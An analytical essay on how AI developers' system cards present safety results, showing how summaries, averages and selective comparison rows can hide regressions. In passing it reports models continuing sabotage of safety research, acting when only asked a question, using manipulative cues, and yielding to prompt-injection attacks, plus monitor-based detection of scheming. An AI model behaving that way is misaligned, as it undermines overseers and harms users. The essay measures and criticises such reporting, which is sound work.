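Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research organization Simula, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They examined how open the developers were and whether outsiders could verify the claims, but did not test the models. Simula lists the full study, *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*, on its *CAISS reports* page and presents selected findings in a short article.

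Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic reports its safety regressions, but quietly, beneath a "reassuring headline". It calls this the clearest sign that the company presents the model as better than the evidence shows. It cites worse handling of self-harm, weaker resistance to prompt injection, and a UK AI Security Institute result that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. It also objects that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data.

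The figures on self-harm and browsing support the main charge in Simula's article, but some of its other points need as much care as Anthropic's own summary. The article gives the impression that resistance to prompt injection got worse in general, although Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in three of the four settings. The sevenfold figure probably comes from tests of whether the model continues misbehaviour written in its name. Anthropic cites the institute's work as evidence on that point, which is narrower than the article's claim. The article also criticizes a safeguard that reduced the model's performance without telling users. By June 11, two days after the card's date, Anthropic had replaced it with one that hands the request to an Opus model, according to the company's changelog.

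The researchers found comparable regressions in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and concluded that the whole industry has the problem. The first results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) partly supports this conclusion. It covers responses to deliberately difficult prompts in nine categories of disallowed content, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in six of them. The share of acceptable responses fell from 98.7% to 95.9% on self-harm and from 100% to 92.5% on extremism. Immediately below the table, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 "performs on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking" and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. It doesn't say which regressions are significant, but it attributes the one on hate to translation requests that didn't break its rules.

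GPT-5.5 also did worse on prompt injection, scoring 96.3% compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5*. If these are the shares of attacks that the models resisted, about one attack in 27 succeeded against GPT-5.5 and one in 500 against GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mowshowitz doubts that a test with scores as high as 99.8% was realistic. OpenAI describes the test in two sentences and prints the scores without discussing the decline.

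Elsewhere, OpenAI is blunter. It estimates that GPT-5.5 is "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessor when working as a coding agent, and it names some of the behaviors responsible, such as acting when the user has only asked a question. "On par" is also much easier to check than anything in Anthropic's executive summary, because the scores are directly above it. A reader who sees "some regressions" on page 3 of the Fable 5 card has to turn to page 79 to learn how large they were.

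### An error against the developer

The clearest mistake in the Fable 5 summary, which gave the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", made the model look worse. This suggests that summaries are not simply advertising, since their mistakes would then all flatter the product.

On June 11 Anthropic fixed the labels on several charts and changed British spellings to American ones throughout the card, but left the wrong risk rating on the first page of the summary, most likely because nobody had compared the summary with the body line by line. It corrected the rating on June 25 and recorded the change in the changelog, so anyone who had quoted the earlier version could see what had happened.

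A wrong number might have been easier to catch. If the body had given a rate of 4.8% and the summary 8.4%, a proofreader could have seen the mismatch without understanding the subject. "Low" and "very low" both sound plausible, so only someone who knew the company's risk assessment would notice that the summary used the wrong one. The word is no easier to interpret today, because Anthropic has since raised its rating to "low", the rating the summary gave by mistake in June.

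The corrected summary gives the risk as "very low" and mentions that general release creates new ways for harm to arise. It still omits the second half of Anthropic's conclusion in section 2.1 of the card, that the risk is higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic included such a comparison in its summary for Claude Sonnet 5, so there is evidently room for one.

### What medicine has learned about favourable abstracts

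Doctors often read only the abstract of a paper, and medical researchers have measured what happens when the abstract is more favourable than the results justify. They call this kind of distortion "spin", whether or not it is deliberate, so a study of spin does not have to establish anyone's motive.

In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010), Boutron, Dutton and colleagues measured how common spin is. They screened 616 reports of trials published in December 2006 and selected the 72 in which the treatment had made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. Two readers examined each report for language that made the treatment look beneficial anyway. They found it in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) and 36 full texts (50%), so someone who went on to read the full paper would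 often have met it again.

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether wording changes what experts think. They took published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, rewrote them without it, and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten version. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read an original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero, but these clinicians had experience of research and were presumably hard to mislead.

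The favourable wording in the original abstracts also led clinicians to rate the trials as slightly less rigorous, so some of them may have sensed that something was wrong. It made them more interested in reading the full article, too. That interest could lead a reader to the correct result within the hour if the document is a ten-page paper, but is less likely to if it is a 319-page system card.

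In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) compared press releases about 70 trials with the original papers and with news stories. They found spin in 28 of the abstracts' conclusions (40%) and in 33 of the press releases (47%). A press release was 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract did. None of the other factors they tested, including the type of journal, the source of funding and the size of the trial, was associated with spin in the press release. Of the 41 trials that reached the news, 21 had coverage with spin, mostly of the same kind as in the abstract and press release. These results don't prove that spin in the abstract caused the rest, since the same scientists may have influenced both the abstract and the press release.

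AI probably has a close but shorter parallel to this path from abstract to news story. A medical paper usually goes through peer review, and the press release often comes from a university or a journal. Anthropic itself wrote the Fable 5 card, its summary and the launch post, so fewer outsiders could question favourable wording. The summary's "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and the launch post's "similar to that of Opus 4.8" are close enough to suggest that wording is carried over between such documents, though this is only one example.

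The medical percentages do not carry over to system cards. Researchers who run a trial are supposed to name one main outcome in advance, which gives anyone looking for spin a fixed result to compare with the abstract. Anthropic ran dozens of safety tests on Mythos 5 and did not name a main one, so fair-minded readers could disagree about whether a summary should lead with the Gray Swan record or the browsing result, with no protocol to settle it. Boutron and colleagues also chose trials in which the treatment had failed to show a benefit on its main outcome, while Mythos 5 improved on many tests and declined on others. Critics can also check a medical abstract against journ
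rules for what it should contain, but system cards have no such standard.

The 2014 experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with system cards. Researchers could give half of a group of software buyers the Fable 5 summary as published, and the other half a version that included the self-harm and browsing figures. They could then ask both halves whether they would use the model for a support line or let it browse the web unsupervised. If the two groups gave similar answers, the choice between adjectives and numbers would matter less than critics of system cards suppose.

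## Averages that hide a decline in one category

Putting numbers in an executive summary would solve only part of the problem, because a summary has room for few numbers and most would be averages. A steady or rising average can hide a sharp decline in one category, as with the invented Model B.

### How gains offset losses

An overall score is normally a weighted mean. If a test has n categories with scores x₁ to xₙ, and each category's weight w is its share of the total (so that the weights add up to 1), then:

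overall score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

When the category weights stay the same from one model to the next, the change in the overall score is the weighted sum of the changes in each category. A decline in one category therefore lowers the overall score only in proportion to that category's weight, and gains in other categories can offset it.

In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and combines them into one harmless response rate. It doesn't give the number of requests per area, so suppose that each has a weight of 1/16. If one area falls by 8 points and the other fifteen rise by half a point each, the overall rate changes by:

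(−8 + 15 × 0.5) / 16 = −0.5 / 16 ≈ −0.03 points

In the area that declined, the model might now give harmful help 11 times in 100 instead of 3. Mythos 5's overall rate would fall from 97.09% to 97.06%, and both round to 97.1%.

The requests are also in seven languages, which makes 112 combinations of area and language. If these were equal in size, a drop from 97% to 47% in one of them, such as Hindi requests about one type of crime, would lower the overall rate by less than half a percentage point.

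Anthropic publishes separate tables of single-message results for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and elections. Mythos 5 scores above its overall rate on all four, so its weaker areas are presumably among those without a separate table, and readers can't tell which they are.

### How the developers group their results

OpenAI usually reports safety results by category and summarizes them in a sentence instead of a single score. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a table of nine categories of disallowed content, tested with deliberately difficult prompts. The figures below are the percentages of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules. The last row is not in the card and weights each category equally.

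| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.3 | 100.0 | +7.7 |
| Self-harm | 95.3 | 98.7 | +3.4 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.9 | 97.1 | −0.8 |
| Harassment | 81.0 | 79.0 | −2.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 99.1 | 96.6 | −2.5 |
| Sexual content | 96.1 | 93.3 | −2.8 |
| Hate | 97.9 | 94.3 | −3.6 |
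| Violence | 90.9 | 83.1 | −7.8 |
| Simple mean | 94.5 | 93.6 | −0.9 |

The share of responses that broke the rules on violence rose from 9.1% to 16.9%, but a gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour almost exactly cancels that loss, and the mean falls by less than a point. Below the table, OpenAI writes that the new model "generally performs on par" with the old one and names the two categories with statistically significant improvements. It doesn't mention the six declines or say whether they were significant. Readers can still find the declines in the table, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had printed only the mean.

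Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports five automated results, three of them on safety, and gives only the change from the previous model for each. The rate of unsafe responses fell by 0.4 percentage points for text in general and did not change for images, but it rose by 5.4 points in the multilingual test. Google concludes that the model "performs similarly" to its predecessor, but that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly". Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether unsafe responses went from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Google says that its staff reviewed the losses and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

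Google DeepMind described an earlier improvement of the same size more warmly. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the multilingual rate improved by 5.45 points, and the company wrote that the model "outperforms" its predecessor on multilingual and content safety. The tests may have changed between the two cards, but a reader who compared only the wording would think the improvement was much larger than the later decline.

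Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on average across three safety tests while getting worse on two of them. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says the model "outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone". Its table, which also appears on Google DeepMind's web page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, shows that unsafe responses rose by 0.10 points for text and 0.11 points in the multilingual test, and fell by 0.33 points for images. The mean of the three improved by 0.04 points. These changes are too small to be a concern, and Google labels the two losses "non-egregious", but the mean would still show an improvement if all three changes were fifty times larger.

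### Rare and severe events

An average can also hide a few very bad results among many good ones. Anthropic reports the mean score across about 2,900 investigations for each of several dozen behaviours in the automated behavioural audit. Scores run from 1 to 10, and for most behaviours a higher score is worse.

If 29 investigations, or 1% of the total, went from a score of 1 to a score of 10, the mean would rise by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. It would rise by just as much if 261 investigations went from 1 to 2. A chart of the mean could therefore look the same whether the model might have deleted 29 customers' data or been slightly careless 261 times.

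The effect is stronger because the judge model scores nearly every transcript on every behaviour, whatever the transcript is about. A conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content, which will almost always be 1. If only 145 of the 2,900 investigations give the tested model a real opportunity to do something reckless, and it does the worst possible thing in a fifth of them, that is again 29 investigations and a mean of 1.09. A company whose use resembled those 145 scenarios would want to know about the one-in-five failure rate.

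Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. This is reasonable because every model faces the same scenarios, but averaging also shrinks any difference between models that appears in only one category. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of whether a model continues sabotage that is already under way, Mythos 5 continued it 14% of the time and Mythos Preview 2%. If that test had been 100 of the audit's 2,900 investigations, with a score of 10 for each continuation and 1 for everything else, the mean would have been 1.006 for Mythos Preview and 1.043 for Mythos 5, a difference of about 0.04 despite the sevenfold difference in how often they continued the sabotage.

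Anthropic avoids this dilution in part of its test of destructive actions in coding sessions. It flagged only 1–2% of sessions, so it calculated the severity of damage only over runs in which the model did something destructive. If 2% of runs were destructive and their average damage doubled from 3 to 6 on the ten-point scale, the mean over all runs would rise from 0.06 to 0.12.

Sometimes a combined score moves in the opposite direction from the count that matters. On the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test of social bias, Mythos 5 wrongly picked the stereotyped person in 51 of nearly 30,000 cases, compared with 17 for Mythos Preview. Yet the bias score on the same questions went from −1.61 for Mythos Preview to −1.80 for Mythos 5, which means that the answers leaned further away from stereotypes overall. Anthropic reasonably calls 51 "a small number overall" and gives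 both counts in the text, so readers can judge for themselves.

### Success rates and failure rates

When a model succeeds nearly every time, success rates make changes look small. A fall from 99% to 98% is only one percentage point, but it doubles the failure rate.

A small decline matters even more when an attacker can keep trying. If the model has an independent 99% chance of blocking each attempt, its chance of blocking all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 98%, it is about 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this kind of measure for conversations in which an attacker tries to talk the model out of its rules. The model succeeds over a given number of attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

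In a pilot test described in the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply, and estimated how often each model's replies would follow the rules. For violence, the estimate fell from 99.9892% to 99.9867%. Few readers would notice that change, but it means failures rose 23%, from 108 to 133 per million replies. Harassment failures fell from 559 to 466 per million. OpenAI calls these estimates imperfect and uses them mainly to look for large regressions, and its other safeguards would stop some of the failures.

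A small gain in percentage points can also hide a large improvement. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that used hidden instructions, up from 96.23%. The gain is less than four points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 476.

A card that reports some results as failure rates and others as success rates can make gains and losses hard to compare. Anthropic reports over-refusal as a failure rate, so the improvement from 0.35% for Opus 4.8 to 0.03% for Mythos 5 is obvious. But it reports responses to harmful requests as a success rate, so a 15% increase in failures appears as a drop from 97.46% to 97.09%.

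Failure rates can mislead too. A critic could quote "failures doubled" without mentioning that the rate rose from one in a million to two in a million. Printing the numbers of failures and attempts prevents both misunderstandings.

### Charts that are hard to quote

Anthropic has a good reason to shorten the vertical axis in its charts of the audit scores. On an axis from 1 to 10, a rise from 1.00 to 1.09 takes up 1% of the chart's height, too little to see. On an axis from 1 to 1.5, it takes up 18%. But readers then have to check the axis of every chart, because bars of equal height in two charts can stand for very different scores.

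Cutting off the bottom of a chart's axis makes small differences look large. If the axis starts at 95%, a bar for 98% is a quarter shorter than a bar for 99%. A developer could use a full axis for its declines and a shortened one for its gains without printing anything false.

Printing the values would fix most of this. Without them, a reporter has to estimate a score from the height of a bar or repeat the developer's description. Printing them is practical, since Anthropic puts the exact rate and count above each bar in another chart in the same chapter, which shows how often its safeguards blocked requests.

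### The case for averages

Small categories give noisy results. In the test of long conversations about self-harm, the margin of error for Mythos 5 is 14 points either way, compared with 0.2 points for its overall rate on single harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes three of gpt-5-main's declines to natural noise in the test. If OpenAI is right, a writer who reported all the model's declines as real would have been wrong about some of them.

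Results by category can also depend heavily on how the developer analyses them. In March 2026, OpenAI reported how well a monitor could detect various kinds of misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning. The average was lower than for GPT-5 Thinking. Tests with impossible tasks were among the weak spots, while "agentic misalignment" (tests of whether a model schemes or sabotages its work on its own initiative) had improved substantially. In April, OpenAI published a revised analysis that filtered out noisy cases. The average was still somewhat lower than for GPT-5 Thinking, but impossible tasks had now improved and agentic misalignment was one of two groups that had regressed substantially. Anyone who quoted the March result for either category would therefore have reported the opposite of the revised finding, although the lower average held up.

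OpenAI suspects that flaws in the tests cause much of the remaining decline, and it plans to leave two of the tests out of future cards until it has improved them. The model did badly on these two, so leaving them out will probably raise the average even if nothing else changes.

Publishing more figures also gives people more to choose from when they quote. Anthropic would have to publish 896 rates to cover every combination of area and language for each model and setting in its current table. At the usual 95% standard, a new model no different from the old one would by chance look significantly worse in about three of the 112 combinations of area and language, and significantly better in about three others. Critics and marketers could each quote only the results that suited them. Most readers could not make sense of 896 rates unless someone summarized them.

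These are good reasons to publish an average, but they don't justify leaving out the category results. If the results for a serious category are too noisy to interpret, the developer can run more tests in it. The objection about choice is weaker when the developer commits to a few breakdowns in advance and reports them for every model. Some categories should not be averaged together. Anthropic, for example, reports its scores for long conversations by area instead of combining them, and it warns against comparing them across categories because some of its grading rubrics are harder than others.

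### What to print beside an average

A reader needs to know at least which category has the lowest score, which one fell the most, and how many rose and how many fell. For the GPT-5.4 table, two sentences would cover this: "The mean was 93.6%, compared with 94.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with two categories up, six down and one unchanged. The lowest score was 79.0%, for harassment, and the largest decline was in violence, from 90.9% to 83.1%." They are longer than "on par" but short enough for an executive summary or a news story.

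OpenAI has sometimes named the categories that declined. For GPT-5, it identified the two in which gpt-5-main's decline was statistically significant, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and added that the failures in the second were of low severity. For GPT-5.1, it called safety performance "comparable" overall but listed harassment, hateful language and sexual content as areas where the thinking model had declined. The published harassment score fell from 81.5% to 74.7%. Four months later, OpenAI mentioned only the improvements in its overall assessment of GPT-5.4, even though that model's score on violence fell by more than the harassment score had for GPT-5.1.

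When failures differ in severity, an average should be reported with a count of the severe ones. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This separates serious cases from minor ones, but the safety overview gives only the ratio, so readers can't tell whether the flags fell from about 2,000 to 1,000 or from about 10 to 5. For the behavioural audit, Anthropic could print the number of investigations that scored 7 or higher next to each mean, so that readers could distinguish 29 severe failures from 261 minor ones.

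## Missing, changing and favourable comparison rows

Readers can see most of the declines described so far only because the developer printed an earlier model's score next to the new one. For example, Fable 5 scored 58% through the API on long conversations about self-harm. From that score alone, a reader couldn't tell whether it was an improvement or a decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, scored 74%.

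A single score is enough for some purposes. A counselling service that has never used an AI model and won't accept less than 90% can rule out this configuration on the 58% alone. A service that already uses a Claude model and is considering an upgrade needs a comparison row for its current model.

### No earlier model

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of late 2025, about 75,000 prompts to see how malicious users might exploit it on subjects such as extremism. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the rate of overtly harmful responses "low" but gives neither the rate nor a result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't tell whether the newer model did better or worse.

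Three months later, Kowal, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, compared the two models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). They asked models to persuade people on topics ranging from harmless opinions about food to joining a terrorist group. On the clearly harmful topics, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with fewer than 10%, so the behaviour was avoidable.

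The two results are compatible, because a model can give few harmful responses across 75,000 varied prompts and still comply with nearly every request of one particular kind. The outside testers also had a slightly earlier version of the model. But a customer who read only that the rate was "low" had no reason to suspect that Gemini 3 Pro was worse than its predecessor at anything in this area.

Google DeepMind did compare the two models on manipulation. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it was instructed to persuade or simply to help someone reach a decision. In a study with 610 people, however, it was not significantly better at changing their beliefs or behaviour. The summary table near the front of the report covers only effectiveness, with the words "no significant uplift versus prior models". Kowal and colleagues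 consider their result consistent with the increase in manipulative cues and argue that Google's study had too little data to rule out an increase in effectiveness.

How Gemini 3 Pro compares with Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on its settings. It complied about 90% of the time with reasoning effort set to low and about 25% of the time with it set to high, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one that described the exchange as research and one that urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, compliance was 75%. The rate also varied widely between the several versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had released. A fair comparison row for this test would have to name the version and the reasoning setting, and might still need more than one line.

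### An older or weaker model

When a card does include earlier models, whether the new model improved can depend on which of them it is compared with. In the first results table of the Fable 5 card's chapter on harmful requests, for example, Mythos 5's harmless response rate is 97.09%.

| Earlier model | Harmless response rate | Difference for Mythos 5 (points) | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
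| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86% | +1.23 | −30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | −0.37 | +15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | −0.62 | +27% |

Anthropic prints all three rows, and its margins of error, at most 0.24 points, are smaller than any of these differences. A writer who quotes only one row could truthfully report either that the new model is safer than an earlier one or that it is less safe.

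Mythos Preview is the predecessor by name, and the improvement over it is the relevant result for partners moving from it to Mythos 5. Most customers will instead replace Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, and for them the relevant result is a small decline, from 97.46% to 96.94% through the API and from 98.79% to 98.51% on claude.ai. For those moving from Sonnet 4.6, Fable 5 is 0.77 points worse through the API but 0.22 points better on claude.ai.

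The rows also differ in how Anthropic produced them. Opus and Sonnet models can work with or without extended reasoning, which Anthropic calls "thinking", and their scores combine both conditions. The scores for the Mythos and Fable models come from thinking alone. Anthropic says it needed a standard way to report scores because some models support both conditions and others only one. Mythos Preview, the comparison row that makes Mythos 5 look best, is also the only one measured under the same condition as Mythos 5.

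This probably doesn't reverse the comparison with Opus 4.8. If its score is a simple average of the two conditions, thinking would have to lower its harmless response rate by more than 0.74 points for Opus 4.8 with thinking to fall below Mythos 5. If thinking raised the rate, the gap would be wider than the table shows. The table doesn't give the two conditions separately, so a customer who always runs Opus 4.8 with thinking on has no exact figure for that setting.

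A row for an older model can also exaggerate an increase in capability. In a test of whether models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 70.8% for Mythos Preview. It is accurate to say either that Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 or that it succeeded about a quarter more often than Mythos Preview. The first comparison makes the gain look sudden, although most of it had already come with Mythos Preview.

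A card that compares a model only with its immediate predecessor will show no decline if the predecessor had already regressed and the new model stays at the same level. In its Gemini 3.1 Pro card of February 2026, Google reports that the model's peak result on a measure of changing people's beliefs was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and that the two performed similarly on content safety in general. Those statements would be true even if Gemini 3.1 Pro had inherited every weakness that Kowal and colleagues found in Gemini 3 Pro. Only a row for Gemini 2.5 Pro could show whether Google had reversed the decline.

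### A different model for each test

A developer has even more freedom if it can choose a different comparison model for each test. The table below uses real scores from the Fable 5 card, but the selection is invented.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Row printed | Row left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled harmlessly | 97.09% | Mythos Preview, 95.86% | Opus 4.8, 97.46% |
| Benign requests refused | 0.03% | Opus 4.8, 0.35% | Mythos Preview, 0.01% |
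| Successful attacks with hidden instructions while coding | 0.41% | Opus 4.8, 2.09% | Mythos Preview, 0.0% |

Mythos 5 wins all three comparisons with the left-hand rows and loses all three with the right-hand rows, though the numbers are accurate in both versions. Readers can detect the selection because the comparison model changes from line to line, but they can easily miss this when the results are on different pages. No choice of row would have hidden Mythos 5's result on long conversations about self-harm, where it scored below every older model in the table.

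Mowshowitz accuses Google of this practice in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). He says Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others "to ensure Argon always wins the comparison". Of several cases, he considers the clearest to be the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The comparison model does change in his summary of the report. Argon is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at withholding forbidden content, but on resisting hidden instructions it "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests". This doesn't establish that Google chose the rows for their results. The charge is right only if the model missing from a comparison would have beaten Argon. Mowshowitz also judges Argon to be much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in nearly every respect, which makes unreported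 losses on capability tests unlikely, but a stronger model can easily be more sycophantic. Until someone compares the missing scores with the published ones, the accusation that Google chose comparisons that Argon would win is one experienced reader's judgement.

The use of two models has an innocent explanation, since Argon has no obvious predecessor. Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro but then apparently chose to concentrate on Gemini 4, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the last model in the more powerful line, but it was eight months old. Gemini 3.8 Flash was only a month old, but Google designed it to be cheap to run. Either is a reasonable choice, and customers were using both, which is a good reason to print both rows every time instead of switching between them.

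Readers can't settle the matter from the older models' cards, because the safety tables Google published for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash cover five tests that don't include sycophancy.

### A revised test

Sometimes the earlier score exists, but the developer has since changed the test. Before testing Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced its set of test requests about violence because it wanted better coverage of people seeking practical help with mass violence. The new set has fewer requests for rhetoric, such as arguments that justify violence, and more about planning and logistics.

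If violence accounts for a sixteenth of all requests and the new set lowers a model's score in that area by ten points, the model's overall rate falls by about 0.6 points. That is more than the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so a reader who took the Opus 4.8 score from an older card could misjudge which model was safer. Comparisons within the new table are sound as long as Anthropic also ran the older models on the new requests, and its warning that their scores may differ from those in earlier cards suggests that it did.

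According to the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, Google DeepMind also keeps refining its automated tests to reduce wrong verdicts in both directions, and updates the queries to keep them balanced. It warns that the results are therefore not directly comparable with those in previous Gemini cards. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has the same warning.

A developer has good reason to revise a test if its grader often mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, or if every model passes it and it can't distinguish between them. Keeping a bad test for continuity would give readers a long series of misleading numbers. But the developer can usually run the old model on the new test, so a revision is rarely a reason to leave out the comparison row.

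Google DeepMind handled one such transition well in its Gemini 3 Pro report. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in Google's existing set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy, so it had worked with another organisation on a harder set that simulates whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 new challenges. If Google had printed only the new result, readers would have had no sign that the model was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. Google also retired several other cybersecurity tests, saying they added little information.

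Changing a threshold can make results hard to compare across models, just as changing a test can. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons under Google's previous safety framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework. Yet it did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, so a reader who compared only the verdicts might wrongly conclude that the newer model knew less. Google DeepMind explains next to the verdict that it considers the new framework better calibrated to real-world harm. It kept its precautions in place anyway.

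### A change without the scores

When Google reports only the change from a predecessor, as it did with the multilingual result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, readers can infer only a minimum for one of the two scores. For example, the rate of unsafe responses to text fell by 0.4 percentage points, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate must have been at least 0.4%.

Even the direction of a change can be hard to read. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card lists a change of "+0.10%" for text safety, which is a decline because the test counts violations, though it looks like an improvement. Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but the colours disappear when someone copies the table into an email. The percent sign is also ambiguous. Only the text above the table makes clear that the changes are absolute (from 2.0% to 2.1%, say) and not a tenth of a percent of the old rate. Google DeepMind fixed both problems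 in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card by writing "pp" for percentage points and adding "lower is better" where it applies.

It is not always clear which model the change is measured against. The column heading in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card names Gemini 3.0 Pro, but a footnote to the tone score refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, the heading names Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the footnote refers to Gemini 3 Flash. Google most likely carried the footnotes over from older cards without updating them. The mistake is trivial when the tone score moves by 0.02 points, but readers cannot resolve the discrepancy without the underlying scores, which they do not have.

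Without those scores, readers also can't check the text that accompanies the table. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash has "low unjustified refusals", but the table shows only that such refusals rose by 1.1 points, so the card contains no figure that could confirm or refute "low". Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" its predecessor on safety and tone. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called the same everyday safety numbers "a wash", which fits the table better because none of the changes in it is larger than a third of a point.

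Adding up the changes from several cards doesn't reliably show the overall change either. The multilingual gain with Gemini 3.6 Flash and the loss with Gemini 3.8 Flash almost cancel out, but that sum leaves out any change with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came between them. Google also warns against comparing results across cards.

One advantage of a table of changes is that a regression printed in red with a plus sign is hard to overlook. In a table of absolute scores, readers have to do the subtraction themselves. Google could keep this advantage by printing the change next to the two scores.

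### Rebuilding a missing row

If a card leaves out the model that a reader cares about, the previous card may supply the score:

1. Find the most recent card or addendum that reports results for the older model.
2. Look for the same test, going by its description as well as its name, and copy the score together with its margin of error and the conditions of the test.
3. Find a third model that appears in both cards, and compare its two scores.
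4. If they agree, put the older model's score next to the new one and note which card it came from. If they differ, something about the test has changed, and the row isn't safe to use.

For example, a company that still uses GPT-5.2 Thinking might want to know how GPT-5.5 compares on difficult prompts about self-harm and extremism. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card has scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking has identical scores in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards, so the company can use GPT-5.4 Thinking to compare the other two models.

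| Acceptable responses | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 95.3% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in both categories, but worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking only on extremism. Both comparisons are correct, and which one is relevant to a customer depends on the model they are upgrading from.

The matching scores are encouraging but don't prove that the tests are the same. OpenAI may have copied the old results into the new card instead of running GPT-5.4 Thinking again, in which case they would match even if the prompts or the grader had changed. A reader should therefore also compare what the two cards disclose about the test. These are the differences most likely to spoil a comparison:

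| What to compare | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Requests | Anthropic replaced its requests about violence before testing Mythos 5 |
| Grader | Anthropic switched to a newer model to grade malicious coding requests |
| Reasoning setting | Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of harmful persuasion requests on the low setting and 25% on the high one |
| Product | Fable 5's harmless response rate is 96.94% through the API and 98.51% on claude.ai |
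| Model version | Outside testers had an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro than customers got |
| Number of attempts | Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge |

Google DeepMind counts a cybersecurity challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and the number of attempts depends on the model and the difficulty of the challenge. Two equally skilled models could therefore get very different scores. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200.

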